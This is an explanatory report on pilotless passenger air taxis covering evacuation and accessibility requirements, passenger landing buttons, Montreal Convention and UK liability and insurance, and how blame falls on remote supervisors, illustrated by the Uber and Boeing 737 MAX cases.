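The Chinese conditions require the cabin to protect occupants from injuries that would stop them getting out, even if the landing damages the aircraft. People inside and outside must be able to find the exits easily and open them by a "simple and obvious" method, so a bystander could help. The interior must be lit well enough for passengers to follow instructions and leave.

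These conditions require a design that allows quick evacuation, but they set no time limit and do not specify a trial with untrained passengers. Manufacturers of airliners with more than 44 seats must show that everyone can leave within 90 seconds using half the exits. That test depends on trained crew who open doors and shout instructions, so it would show little about a cabin without crew.

A useful trial for an air taxi would put people who had seen only the normal briefing into a dark, smoky cabin tilted to one side. Some runs should have no voice link. The EHang EH216-S has gull-wing doors, which open upward, so the trial should also include a cabin lying on its side with one door against the ground. Two uninjured people can probably leave a small cabin quickly, so the results would be more informative if one of them pretended to be unconscious.

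Flotation is optional under the Chinese conditions. A manufacturer that seeks approval for emergency flotation must fit a system that keeps the aircraft in its intended position on the water, with the exits above the surface. Approval for ditching, a deliberate emergency landing on water, requires exits that people can use in every stable floating position. It also requires a flotation system that activates automatically, so neither passengers nor a supervisor should have to inflate the floats.

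According to 50SKYSHADES's *EHang continues to promote operations and commercial deployment of EH216-S*, EHang said in an earlier statement that the EH216-S would not operate over water, but then mentioned the needs of particular sites and routes. An aircraft that takes off beside a river may come down in it. The Fidelity writer's flight started from a test site on the Pearl River in Guangzhou. For such sites, a regulator could require flotation or at least life jackets, even if the planned route stays over land.

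Rescuers who are nearby can do some of what crew would do. EHang's own standard for landing sites includes a chapter on rescue and firefighting (EHang, 2020). That helps passengers who come down at such a site, but an emergency landing may be in a field, where the first person to arrive could be a passer-by who has never seen this kind of aircraft.

### Passengers who need help

The same instructions could be given in speech, written text and simple pictures, so that deaf and blind passengers can follow them. Passengers could choose a language when they book, so that recordings and screens use it from the start. A live conversation is harder, because the supervisor on the ground may need an interpreter within seconds. Recorded commands would be quicker and more reliable for the most urgent instructions, such as "stay seated" and "open the door now".

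These measures would not get passengers out of a burning cabin if they cannot walk. The Law Commission points out that current aviation accessibility rules cover help for disabled passengers, not aircraft design. Without crew, much of that help may disappear. Britain's public sector equality duty requires public bodies to consider how their decisions affect disabled people. The Commission expects this duty to encourage accessible design when the regulator writes its rules for pilotless air taxis.

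The duty requires the regulator to consider disabled people's needs but does not guarantee an aircraft they can use. In a consultation response published by the Law Commission, the UK's Civil Aviation Authority agreed that these needs "merit particular attention" in designing aircraft and their supporting systems. Wisk says it wants its aircraft to be accessible to everyone. None of this establishes how a wheelchair user would get out after an emergency landing.

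An operator could accept only passengers who can open the door and climb out unaided. That would be easy to enforce, but it would exclude small children and many disabled people. The operator could instead require them to bring a companion, as UK rules already let airlines do when this is necessary for safety. In a two-seat aircraft, a disabled passenger would then have to pay for both seats, while others could pay for just one.

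With better design, fewer passengers would need a companion. A low door sill, a seat that slides outward and a handle that needs little strength would help disabled passengers and anyone who breaks a wrist in a crash. Young children would still need an adult, however simple the handle, so operators should not carry them unaccompanied, even on short flights.

### Should passengers have a button that makes the aircraft land?

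Some small aircraft already let passengers start an automatic landing. In the Cirrus Vision Jet, a passenger can do this by opening a guard on the cabin ceiling and pressing a switch, and the pilot can cancel it. Berendsen, a Boeing 747 captain, approves of this in *Single-pilot operations* because the pilot on board keeps the final say. He argues that command should never move to the ground.

The Cirrus switch is for passengers whose pilot has collapsed. In a pilotless air taxi, software already flies the aircraft and can land it, so a button would only let passengers decide when to land. Nobody on board would be trained to judge whether that decision was a mistake. The Chinese conditions do not require a landing control for passengers.

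A button that triggers a landing could help because passengers may notice a problem before any sensor does, and calling the ground takes time. But people may also press it because of turbulence, an argument or curiosity, and every unplanned landing carries some risk.

Suppose that in 50,000 flights, passengers press the button once for a real emergency and 50 times by accident or out of fright. If each unplanned landing has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing someone, the false alarms add

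50 × 1/10,000 = 0.005 expected fatal landings

The button would then be worthwhile only if it reduced the chance of a death in the real emergency by more than half a percentage point, compared with calling the ground. If a call took 20 seconds, the button would probably achieve this in thick smoke. It would probably not do so for a collapsed passenger, and could do harm by landing the aircraft in the nearest field instead of beside the hospital. If most false alarms ended on a prepared pad, each landing would be less risky, and a smaller reduction would justify the button.

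A button to request a landing would avoid most of these problems. Pressing it would open the voice link and start a ten-second countdown, like Garmin Autoland's. During the countdown, the supervisor could cancel the landing or choose a better site. If nobody answered, or the link had failed, the aircraft would land at the nearest safe site.

The cancel control should be on the ground, so that an attacker in the cabin could not stop a landing that the victim had requested. If no safe site is within reach, the software should ignore a request to land and tell the passengers how long they have to wait. During a storm, frightened passengers in several aircraft might press their buttons within the same minute, which is another reason to reserve a separate emergency pad for each aircraft.

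## Who pays after a crash?

When a pilotless air taxi crashes, injured passengers and the families of the dead will usually claim compensation from the operator. On many flights they won't have to show that anyone made a mistake, a rule known as *strict liability*. The operator's insurer pays the claim, then tries to recover some of the money from whoever caused the crash, such as the aircraft's manufacturer. Removing the pilot could matter a great deal for large claims, though it changes little for small ones.

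### The Montreal Convention

The main rules come from the Montreal Convention of 1999, a treaty on what airlines owe their passengers. Article 17 makes the carrier liable if an accident kills a passenger or causes bodily injury on board or while passengers are getting on or off (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Convention for the Unification of Certain Rules for International Carriage by Air*, 2004). In 2024 the Law Commission took the "carrier" to be the air taxi's operator and pointed out that the article does not require a pilot.

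The treaty does not define "accident". In *Air France v. Saks* (1985), the US Supreme Court took it to mean an unexpected or unusual event external to the passenger, and courts in other countries have largely followed. A crash qualifies. American and English courts have also treated a sexual assault by another passenger as an accident. The Law Commission thinks such incidents may become more common when there is no crew to restrain people.

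A heart attack is not itself an accident, because its cause is inside the passenger, but a bad response to it might be. In *Olympic Airways v. Husain* (2004), an asthmatic man died after a flight attendant refused to move him away from smokers, and the US Supreme Court treated the refusal as an accident. A family could argue the same about a supervisor who saw a passenger collapse and refused to divert. Their case would be weaker if nobody on the ground had noticed the collapse.

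English courts do not count psychiatric harm as bodily injury unless it results from physical damage to the body. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice allowed claims for serious psychological injury alone. A passenger left with severe anxiety after an automatic emergency landing might therefore win compensation in Germany but not in England.

The operator must pay the first 151,880 special drawing rights (SDRs) of each passenger's proven loss, even if it did nothing wrong. An SDR is a unit of account defined by the International Monetary Fund. In October 2024, 151,880 SDRs were worth about $202,500, according to ICAO's *International air travel liability limits set to increase, enhancing customer compensation* (2024). The figure rose from 128,821 SDRs on 28 December 2024, according to ICAO's *2024 Revised Limits of Liability Under the Montreal Convention 1999* (2024).

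The operator must also pay any loss above 151,880 SDR unless it can prove that the damage was not due to negligence or another wrongful act by the company, its staff or its agents, or that a third party was solely to blame. According to the standard ticket notice from IATA (2024), the airlines' trade association, there is no financial limit on liability for death or bodily injury.

The operator has to prove its defence, so passengers are in a stronger legal position when a crash is unexplained. If nobody can work out why the software selected a bad landing site, the operator will struggle to show that its own maintenance or supervision played no part.

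Passengers' own mistakes can reduce what they receive, even below the threshold. If a passenger suffers a $100,000 injury in a hard landing and a court attributes a quarter of it to an unfastened seat belt, the operator would owe $75,000. Passengers in a cabin without crew have more chances to make such mistakes because they do more for themselves, though a court might reasonably expect less of someone whose only training was a video.

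Families can get some money before the final result. UK and EU rules require the carrier to make an advance payment within 15 days of identifying the person entitled to it. After a death, the payment must be at least 16,000 SDR. But the Convention gives families only two years to sue, which may not be long enough to learn the cause. The ATSB published its report on Qantas 32 more than two years after the engine burst.

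### Does the Convention cover a short domestic flight?

The Convention applies only to international journeys, but these can include a short flight within one country. Under Article 1, several flights count as a single journey if the parties treated them as a single operation. An air taxi ride across London could fall under the Convention if the passenger had booked it together with a flight from Heathrow to New York.

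The UK also applies the Convention's passenger rules to domestic flights by carriers with a UK operating licence. A modified version covers paid flights by companies without that licence. The EU likewise extends the rules to domestic flights by its licensed carriers.

In other countries, national law decides who pays. After a domestic crash in the United States, families would normally sue under state law and have to prove fault, although courts expect a high standard of care from companies that carry the public. EHang's trial flights in Guangzhou and Hefei are domestic, so Chinese law would govern any claims. Rules that China adopted in 2006 capped a carrier's liability on domestic flights at 400,000 yuan per passenger, or about $55,000. That figure may have changed since, but it is little more than a quarter of the Convention's threshold, which does not cap liability.

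Most of EHang's passengers at Hefei have reportedly been invited guests. On an international journey, the Convention would protect a guest who flew free with an air transport company just as it would a paying passenger. A company planning free trial flights elsewhere should check whether domestic rules there do the same.

### Two deaths and a busy supervisor

Suppose a two-seat air taxi loses a motor on a domestic flight in England. Its software chooses to land in a field crossed by a power line that is missing from its map. The supervisor could have seen the pylons on the camera, but is dealing with a fault on another aircraft. The alert also arrives late because the mobile network is congested. The air taxi hits the line, and both passengers die.

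A court values one family's loss at $600,000 and the other's at $150,000. With the threshold at $202,500, the operator's liability divides as follows:

| | Passenger A | Passenger B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family's loss | $600,000 | $150,000 | $750,000 |
| Owed regardless of fault | $202,500 | $150,000 | $352,500 |
| Owed unless the operator proves a defence | $397,500 | $0 | $397,500 |

The operator will probably have to pay the $397,500 as well. It would have to prove that giving the supervisor several aircraft to watch was reasonable or made no difference. It also cannot claim that the manufacturer was solely to blame if the lack of supervision contributed to the deaths.

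The operator would have a better defence if the air taxi had hit the line five seconds after the motor failed. No supervisor could have helped in that time, so the operator could blame the manufacturer alone, unless its own staff had planned a careless route. Passenger A's family would then have to seek the remaining $397,500 from the manufacturer. As aircraft handle more emergencies by themselves, operators may find it easier to avoid paying the largest part of a claim.

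This defence would be harder to use if the manufacturer also helped to run the flight. A manufacturer that supplied the supervisors, for example, might count as the operator's agent, which would make the operator liable for the manufacturer's mistakes. EHang owns one of the two Chinese operators and part of the other. A court might hesitate to let a subsidiary reduce a family's compensation by blaming its parent company.

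The operator's insurer pays first. UK rules require at least 250,000 SDR of cover per passenger on commercial flights, or about $333,000 at the same exchange rate. An operator with only the minimum cover would have to pay about $267,000 of passenger A's claim itself, and a small company might go bankrupt before paying it.

If the policy instead covers the full $750,000, the insurer can take over the operator's right to sue others, a process called *subrogation*. The Convention leaves the question of who can recover from whom to national law. In England, a company that has paid can ask a court to divide the cost among everyone who is liable for the same deaths.

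Suppose the court gives the aircraft's manufacturer half the blame for relying on the map without a sensor to check it. The landing-site software supplier gets 20% for the outdated map, the operator 20% for its staffing and the network provider 10% for the late alert. But the operator's contract with the network provider rules out any claim for delays.

| Company | Share of blame | Share of the $750,000 | Amount finally paid |
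|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | 50% | $375,000 | $375,000 |
| Software supplier | 20% | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Operator, through its insurer | 20% | $150,000 | $225,000 |
| Network provider | 10% | $75,000 | $0 |

The insurer cannot collect the network provider's $75,000, so it pays that amount too. The provider would probably also deny blame, arguing that it had sold an ordinary mobile connection and that the designers should not have relied on it in an emergency.

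These disputes could last for years, but the families would already have their money. How the cost is divided still matters for safety, because a manufacturer that has to pay for crashes caused by bad maps has a reason to improve them.

### Negligence when nobody chose the landing site

To prove negligence, a claimant must show that a person or company failed to take reasonable care. Software cannot be negligent. AI has no legal personality in English law, according to *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability*, the law firm HSF Kramer's account of a draft by a government-backed group of legal experts. A court would look instead at earlier human decisions, such as who chose the map, how engineers tested the software and who set the number of aircraft the supervisor watched.

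A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports the view in the group's final statement that English common law is flexible enough to deal with harm from AI, with courts extending existing principles a step at a time. That seems plausible for rule-based software like Wisk's, because an expert could replay the flight data and find the rule that ranked the field with the power line above a safer one.

Even an expert may be unable to tell why learned software chose a particular field to land in. The Law Commission warned in 2024 that this could make it impossible to show that the designer had been careless. But a family suing the manufacturer may not need to know how the software made its choice. If the manufacturer never tested the software near power lines, that omission alone could be negligent.

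Courts can also infer negligence from the crash itself. In *George v Eagle Air Services* (2009), the Privy Council did so because aircraft do not usually crash on land and the operator had offered no explanation for this crash. The Law Commission thought a court might draw a similar inference against a manufacturer, although the chain of causes would be more complicated.

A manufacturer may reply that its software is safer than a pilot. If the software chose a fatal landing site in one emergency out of 1,000, and pilots did so in three, that record would help show that using the software was reasonable. It would not excuse a flaw that the company could easily have fixed. If a cheap map update would have shown the power line, failing to install it could still be negligent.

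The standard of reasonable care also depends on what competent engineers normally do. English courts often judge professionals by whether a responsible body of their peers would accept what they did. The Commission suggested that this test could help once the industry has agreed standards for developing learned software.

### People on the ground

Suppose the air taxi had also killed a man walking beneath the power line. He would have had no contract with the operator, and the Montreal Convention would not cover him. In the UK, section 76 of the Civil Aviation Act 1982 makes the aircraft's owner strictly liable for death, injury or damage on the ground, including from objects that fall off the aircraft. The man's family would have to prove their loss and that the aircraft caused it, but not that anyone was careless.

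Leasing an aircraft can change who owes this money. If the owner leases it to another company for more than 14 days and employs none of its crew, that company becomes liable. The Law Commission expects ground crew to count as crew. But if a future air taxi had no crew, a lease of more than 14 days would always move liability to the other company, even if the owner still controlled the flights. In 2024 the Commission wanted the law to reflect what the two companies had agreed.

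Protection for people on the ground differs in other countries. A treaty signed in Rome in 1952 makes the operator strictly liable but caps the total according to the aircraft's weight. Neither the UK nor the United States has joined it. Germany's own law also imposes strict liability with caps based on weight. In most US states, a person on the ground has to prove negligence, though a few, such as New Jersey, impose strict liability.

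In most of the United States, the dog walker's family would therefore have to prove a software error, which is difficult, but in England they would not. The difference matters more for air taxis than for airliners, because air taxis are meant to fly low over cities.

Section 76 does not cover mid-air collisions. If an air taxi struck a police helicopter, the helicopter's pilot would probably have to prove negligence to get compensation from the air taxi's operator. A passenger in the air taxi could claim from the operator up to the threshold without proving negligence.

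### When is landing software defective?

In the UK, families can also claim from the manufacturer under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which makes producers strictly liable for deaths and injuries caused by their defective products. A product is defective if its safety "is not such as persons generally are entitled to expect". Courts consider how the product was marketed, so a manufacturer that advertised its air taxi as safer than a piloted helicopter would raise the level of safety people are entitled to expect from it.

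A death does not prove that the software chose badly. In the earlier example of two landing sites, each occupant had a 2% risk of dying at site A and a 10% risk at site B. Passengers could still die if the software chose A. To show a defect, a family would have to challenge how the software estimated and compared the risks.

The weight that software gives to people on the ground could also lead to claims. If a high weight sent the aircraft to site B, a dead passenger's family could argue that nobody would expect an air taxi to multiply a passenger's risk by five. If a low weight sent it to site A and it killed someone there, that person's family could argue that the weight was too low. The 1987 Act gives the manufacturer a defence when a defect results from obeying a legal requirement. Manufacturers would have reason to welcome a ratio set by law, since a regulator's approval of their own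 ratio might not give them that defence.

Parliament wrote the Act with physical goods in mind. An aircraft is a product, and its manufacturer would be liable for software installed at the factory. But the Law Commission doubted in 2024 that software supplied by download is a product. If a separate company sent out a faulty landing-site update a year later, families might have no claim against it under the Act. The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) include whether to widen the definition of a product.

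A manufacturer has a defence if the defect did not exist when it supplied the product, but this is poorly suited to software that keeps learning after supply. Another defence applies if a producer could not have been expected to discover the defect with the technical knowledge of the time. Years of reviews and tests missed the A330 flaw behind the Qantas 72 dives, and a manufacturer could argue that a rare error in a neural network was similarly hard to find.

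The family then has to prove that the defect caused the death. The Law Commission cites two barristers, Toby Riley-Smith and Lucy McCormick, who give the example of a driverless car that hits a lamppost. The car may have malfunctioned, or it may have swerved to avoid a pedestrian, and if its software uses machine learning, nobody may be able to tell which. A commentator in Unmanned Airspace argues that dividing liability without proof of the cause is guesswork, and wants drones to carry digital flight recorders.

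Victims' families can win product liability claims against manufacturers. In 2015, nearly 13 years after the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen in Germany, Spain's Supreme Court ruled for the families and against the manufacturers of a collision-avoidance system. The court applied the product liability laws of Arizona and New Jersey, where the manufacturers were based.

### New European rules and American limits

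The EU has rewritten its product liability directive to cover software updates and AI, according to *The Law Commission has launched its first review of product liability law*, a summary by the law firm Weightmans. Member states must put the new directive into national law by December 2026, and it applies to products that companies place on the market after that. Claims about aircraft already on the market by then will stay under the old rules.

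The directive also makes defects easier to prove. Freshfields' *Changes on the horizon* explains that courts may in some cases presume a defect, or that the defect caused the damage, unless the manufacturer shows otherwise. In the power-line case, the families could ask a court to order the manufacturer to disclose its test records. If the manufacturer refused, the court would presume the aircraft was defective. The court could also presume a defect if technical complexity made proof excessively difficult and the families had shown that a defect was likely.

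The network provider would probably not be strictly liable, because the directive's recitals exclude internet access services. But an aircraft that became unsafe when it lost its connection could itself be defective. Reed Smith's *The EU's Product Liability Directive* advises companies developing eVTOLs and autonomous aircraft to prepare their contracts and technical controls for the new rules.

Britain may adopt similar changes. The Law Commission's *Product liability* proposals, open for comment until 14 January 2027, would cover software and AI however a company supplies them. A court could presume a defect when evidence is exceptionally hard to obtain, unless the producer disproved it. The Commission would keep the existing defences but update them for digital products. It expects to publish its final report in late 2027, so any change in the law is some way off.

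In the United States, the General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 bars most suits against the manufacturer of a small aircraft once the aircraft is 18 years old. The Act covers aircraft with fewer than 20 passenger seats, unless they were on a scheduled passenger flight at the time of the accident. It would probably cover an air taxi booked on demand, but it would not cover a scheduled airport shuttle.

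No air taxi is close to 18 years old, the age at which the Act can protect its manufacturer from lawsuits. A new part starts its own 18-year period when it is fitted, and a court might have to decide whether a software update counts as a new part. The Act does not block claims by people on the ground, and it does not protect a manufacturer that knowingly hid required safety information from the FAA.

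FAA approval does not automatically protect a manufacturer. In *Sikkelee v. Precision Airmotive* (2016), a federal appeals court let a widow sue over the design of an approved aircraft engine. Suing the FAA is much harder. In 1984 the US Supreme Court rejected claims that the government should pay for alleged carelessness in certifying aircraft, because Congress had kept the government immune from lawsuits over policy judgements of this kind.

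### Are the present rules good enough?

In its 2026 report, the Law Commission concluded that the strict liability rules covering passengers and people on the ground will still work without a pilot. It thought product liability law needed a wider review because of AI and automation.

The Commission is right about the simplest claims. Passenger B's family can recover $150,000 from the operator without knowing anything about the software, just as they could after a helicopter crash. But families with larger losses could be worse off if software takes over tasks that the operator's own pilots used to do, because the operator is responsible for its pilots' mistakes, while the manufacturer may be solely responsible for a software error.

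Some respondents to the Commission worried that the strict liability limit for passengers' claims might become too low. They wanted to update the Montreal Convention rather than create separate rules for pilotless aircraft, and some saw the issue as a problem for all of aviation. The Commission urged the government to raise the matter with ICAO.

A higher threshold would remove many disputes about fault. At $600,000, it would cover passenger A's whole loss. It would also raise insurance costs, which would burden small operators most. But an operator can spread the loss across thousands of fares more easily than a family can absorb it.

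Britain has already gone further for driverless cars. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer compensates people injured or killed when an insured car crashes while driving itself, then recovers the money from whoever was responsible. However large an injured passenger's claim, the insurer cannot avoid paying by proving that the manufacturer was at fault. It is hard to see why a passenger in a pilotless air taxi should have less protection than one in a driverless car.

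International liability rules are unlikely to change soon. In 2025, Kazakhstan proposed an ICAO study group on a new treaty or protocol about liability for autonomous flights, according to *Autonomous aircraft and the Montreal Convention 1999* (Stovold and Wilson, 2026). ICAO did not add the proposal to its legal work programme, and its next ordinary assembly is in 2028. Stovold and Wilson, who are lawyers, think the Convention is adequate for now because it regulates the carrier rather than the technology. They expect the difficult lawsuits to involve manufacturers and software suppliers.

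Leloudas and Bulut are less satisfied with the present law. In *Unmanned Aircraft Systems and Strict Product Liability in the UK*, they argue that the main cause of accidents will shift from human error to product defects, while the 1987 Act predates the connected systems that will fly these aircraft. If they are right about the causes, more claims will fall under product liability, the weakest part of the law.

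The European approach of sometimes presuming a defect seems fair when the manufacturer holds the code and the flight data, because the manufacturer can then best explain what happened. It seems less fair if the operator lost the recordings or installed an unapproved update. The manufacturer could then have to pay for a crash it did not cause, so it needs a realistic chance to disprove the defect.

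### Insurance

All these rights depend on someone being able to pay. UK operators must insure against harm to people on the ground as well as passengers. The minimum cover for people on the ground depends on the aircraft's maximum take-off mass. For an aircraft with the EH216-S's mass of 620 kilograms, it is 1.5 million SDR (about $2 million), regardless of how many people the aircraft flies over.

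People who responded to the Law Commission wanted the minimum insurance to reflect the risk of the operation instead. They also wanted insurers to have access to incident data, which matters because insurers have so few pilotless passenger flights on which to base a premium. The government has promised legislation that would let ministers set insurance requirements for new kinds of aircraft, but has not settled the details.

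The Commission recommends that the government's review also cover war risk and flights in which one person supervises several aircraft. UK insurance policies must already cover hijacking, sabotage and unlawful seizure. That should include a hacker in another country taking control of an air taxi, but insurers could avoid disputes by saying so in the policy.

When one supervisor is responsible for several aircraft, the insurance payout can depend on how the policy counts accidents. Suppose an operator's policy pays up to $5 million per accident. A supervisor sends three air taxis into a storm, and all three crash at a cost of $4 million each. If the policy treats each crash as a separate accident, the insurer pays $12 million. If it treats the supervisor's decision as a single accident, the insurer pays $5 million and the operator must pay the remaining $7 million.

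A faulty software update could cause losses across a whole fleet on the same day. The insurer would need enough money in reserve to cover all of those losses at once, even if air taxis crashed less often overall than helicopters.

An insurer could charge more for each extra aircraft that a supervisor watches, which would give operators a reason to hire enough staff. Refusing to pay any claim when a supervisor was watching too many aircraft would be harsher, and it would hurt victims' families. The operator might be unable to pay them, leaving them to pursue a manufacturer that could blame the operator's staffing.

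## Who is blamed, and how is the cause established?

Insurers can compensate a family without establishing who was at fault. Prosecutors, employers and journalists will still look for someone to blame, and the remote supervisor is easy to identify. The supervisor was on duty and may have been talking to the passengers when they died, while the engineer who wrote the rule for ranking landing sites may have left the company years earlier.

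### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the person operating an automated system can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the system's reputation. The name comes from a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the people inside.

Blame can fall on the person at the controls without anyone planning it that way. Automation spreads control among designers, managers and operators, but the rules still single out that one person. American regulations make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, and courts have continued to hold pilots to that standard as autopilots have taken over more of the flying.

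One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators thought the reactor had too much water, so they shut off pumps that were sending it more. Early headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and managers had kept the reactor running for weeks even though a pipe kept clogging.

Another is Air France 447, an Airbus A330 that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots raised the nose until the wings stalled. The stall warning then became misleading. At very steep angles the computers treated the sensor reading as invalid and silenced the warning, so when a pilot correctly lowered the nose, it started again. Airbus already knew that this type of sensor could ice up and had begun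 to replace it, but this aircraft still had the old type. American news reports led with the pilots' mistakes.

Elish traces part of the problem to certification. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it hands over to the pilot with the specified amount of time to respond. If the pilot then fails, the failure counts as the pilot's alone. An air taxi's approval could have the same effect. If a regulator assumed that supervisors respond within 10 seconds, one who took 15 would appear to have caused a crash, even if most people would have taken as long.

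Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the public blamed the machine. The technicians could tell that it had malfunctioned only when patients complained of pain. The accidents also became public nearly two years after the first overdose, after investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish therefore expects operators to be blamed mainly when an accident makes news immediately and the operator could see that something was wrong. Both would probably be true if an air taxi crashed in a city while a supervisor watched through its cameras.

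Elish writes about public blame in the United States rather than legal liability. She chose cases that illustrate her idea, so they do not show how common the pattern is. MIT Technology Review, writing about her work, distinguishes who deserves the blame from who gets it. The Uber and Boeing cases are a fairer test of her argument because the courts dealt with them after she made it.

### The Uber test car

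On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was behind the wheel to take over if the software made a mistake. Soon afterwards the city's police chief said Uber was probably not at fault, and did not rule out charges against the driver.

The NTSB's 2019 report found many faults in Uber's system. The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her, each time discarding the record of her movement. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, and that software waited a second before reacting to an emergency, in case of a false alarm. The software alerted Vasquez 0.2 seconds before the impact.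 A few months before the crash, Uber had reduced the staff in each test car from two to one.

The NTSB concluded that Vasquez's phone had distracted her throughout the trip and that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Her lawyers said she had been checking work messages. The board named her inattention as the probable cause, and Uber's poor safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors.

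In 2019 prosecutors said they had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had already settled with members of Herzberg's family. In 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

The outcome partly supports Elish, because only the person nearest the controls was prosecuted. But that person had far more control than Elish's idea assumes. She had a brake pedal and a view of the road, and could have stopped the car without waiting for an alert. The outcome was unfair mostly because so little happened to the company, which had designed the software and chosen to leave one person alone to watch it for hours.

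A Wisk supervisor, who cannot steer or brake, would have a stronger defence than Vasquez did.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The two 737 MAX crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. Boeing fitted the MAX with larger engines, mounted farther forward, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions, so it added software called MCAS to push the nose back down. MCAS acted on a single angle-of-attack sensor, so one false reading could set it off, and it could activate again after the pilots had countered it. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

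Boeing assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would recognise the problem and counter it within about four seconds. A US congressional committee reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic. The NTSB criticised Boeing for testing the effect of MCAS without the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off. The crews on both flights had to work out what was wrong while several warnings were active at once.

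At first, blame fell on the pilots, as Elish would expect. In April 2019 Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, said that the crews had not completely followed procedures in some cases. A senior member of Congress said that pilots trained in the United States would have coped. But the flight recorders had shown that the same software pushed the nose down on both aircraft, and the public soon blamed Boeing more than the pilots.

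The criminal cases ended without a conviction. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and it agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines. In return, prosecutors suspended a charge of conspiracy to defraud the government. In 2024 they decided that Boeing had broken the agreement. The company agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the terms. Prosecutors then agreed that Boeing would pay or invest more than $1.1 billion, and in November 2025 the judge dismissed the case at their request. Some families asked an appeals court to revive it.

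Mark Forkner, the MAX's former chief technical pilot, was the only person to stand trial. Prosecutors accused him of misleading the FAA, while his lawyers called him a scapegoat. In March 2022 a jury acquitted him after deliberating for less than two hours. Muilenburg, who had lost his job in 2019, later paid $1 million to settle regulators' claims that he had misled investors, without admitting or denying them.

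Boeing settled most of the families' lawsuits. In 2021 it accepted liability for the Ethiopian crash, so later trials concerned only how much it owed. A Chicago jury reached the first verdict in November 2025, awarding $28.45 million to the family of Shikha Garg, a United Nations consultant.

The MAX case fits Elish's account in the first few weeks but not in the years that followed. The pilots did not remain the main target of blame, and Boeing paid billions of dollars. The prosecution of Forkner, an employee well below the top of the company, is closer to her idea, although he was not flying the aircraft and the jury acquitted him. The case also shows the opposite danger, that so many people share responsibility for a design that no court convicts any of them.

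Two similar crashes within five months made it hard to keep blaming the pilots. After a single air taxi crash, investigators would have no second accident to compare it with, so the supervisor's reputation would depend more on what the recorders captured.

### When would it be fair to blame a supervisor?

A supervisor deserves blame only for something they could reasonably have done differently. That requires enough time to respond, accurate information, a manageable workload and the authority to change the outcome. If any of these was missing, the operator or manufacturer should normally be accountable instead.

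| What the supervisor needs | Example of unfair blame | Record that could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The aircraft hit a power line five seconds after a motor failed | Times of the fault, the alert and any order |
| Information | The map on the screen showed an empty field | A recording of the screen |
| Authority | The software rejected an order to land elsewhere | Every order and the aircraft's response |
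| Workload | Another aircraft needed help at the same moment | The supervisor's other aircraft and radio calls |

Investigators could also put other supervisors through the same events in a simulator, with the same display and the same number of aircraft, without telling them how the flight ended. If 17 out of 20 made the same choice as the supervisor in the accident, punishing that person would do little for safety, because most replacements would have made the same mistake. If only one did, poor training or carelessness would be a more likely explanation.

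Supervisors can still be seriously at fault. The Law Commission recommends making it a crime to supervise a passenger flight while impaired by drink or drugs, as it is for pilots on board. It also recommends banning remote pilots from working when they are too tired or ill. If a supervisor does work in that state, investigators should still find out who wrote the roster, because a supervisor who hid a sleepless night should be judged differently from one whose employer refused to find a replacement.

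People who were not supervising an automated system may also be blamed for its accidents. Other drivers hit Google's self-driving test cars from behind surprisingly often, and Elish suggests that those drivers may have taken the blame. The test cars may have braked or hesitated in ways the drivers did not expect. A helicopter pilot who failed to predict an air taxi's sudden diversion could be blamed in a similar way, as could a passenger who pressed an emergency button.

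### The case for one named person

The main argument for keeping one person responsible is that everyone knows whose job it is to act. The Law Commission uses it to support giving the remote pilot ultimate legal responsibility for the checks before take-off. If five people each assume that someone else has checked the battery, it may go unchecked. After an accident, companies that share a duty can blame one another for years, which Elish, following the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, calls the problem of many hands.

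This works well for checks before a flight, because the remote pilot has time to ask questions and can fulfil the duty by refusing to let the aircraft leave. It works much less well after a sudden motor failure, when a named supervisor may have neither time to act nor a command that would help.

The law can name a company as the responsible party just as clearly as it can name a person. On flights where nobody can intervene, the Commission would generally make the operator responsible for safety. On supervised flights, the supervisor could answer for their own decisions, and the operator for how many aircraft the supervisor was watching and the quality of the supervisor's display. Both would know their duties in advance, and a crash would not automatically be the supervisor's fault.

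### Criminal liability for breaking safety rules

Current British law could put the blame on a supervisor for failures they had little control over. The Air Navigation Order makes it a crime to break any of more than 500 aviation requirements. When someone breaks one, the law treats the operator and the pilot in command as having broken it too, according to the Law Commission's 2024 paper. They can escape conviction by proving that the breach happened without their "consent or connivance" and that they did everything they reasonably could to prevent it.

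The Commission now recommends that "pilot in command" in the order include a remote pilot. A supervisor could then be charged over something one aircraft's software did while they were helping another aircraft. They would have to prove their own diligence, and the recordings that would prove it might belong to their employer.

Prosecution is unlikely, however. In the decade before 2024, the Civil Aviation Authority won between two and 17 cases a year across all of aviation, and fines were often small. Losing a licence can cost a pilot or company more than a fine. The regulator generally follows a *just culture*, in which penalties are meant to encourage people to report and correct mistakes.

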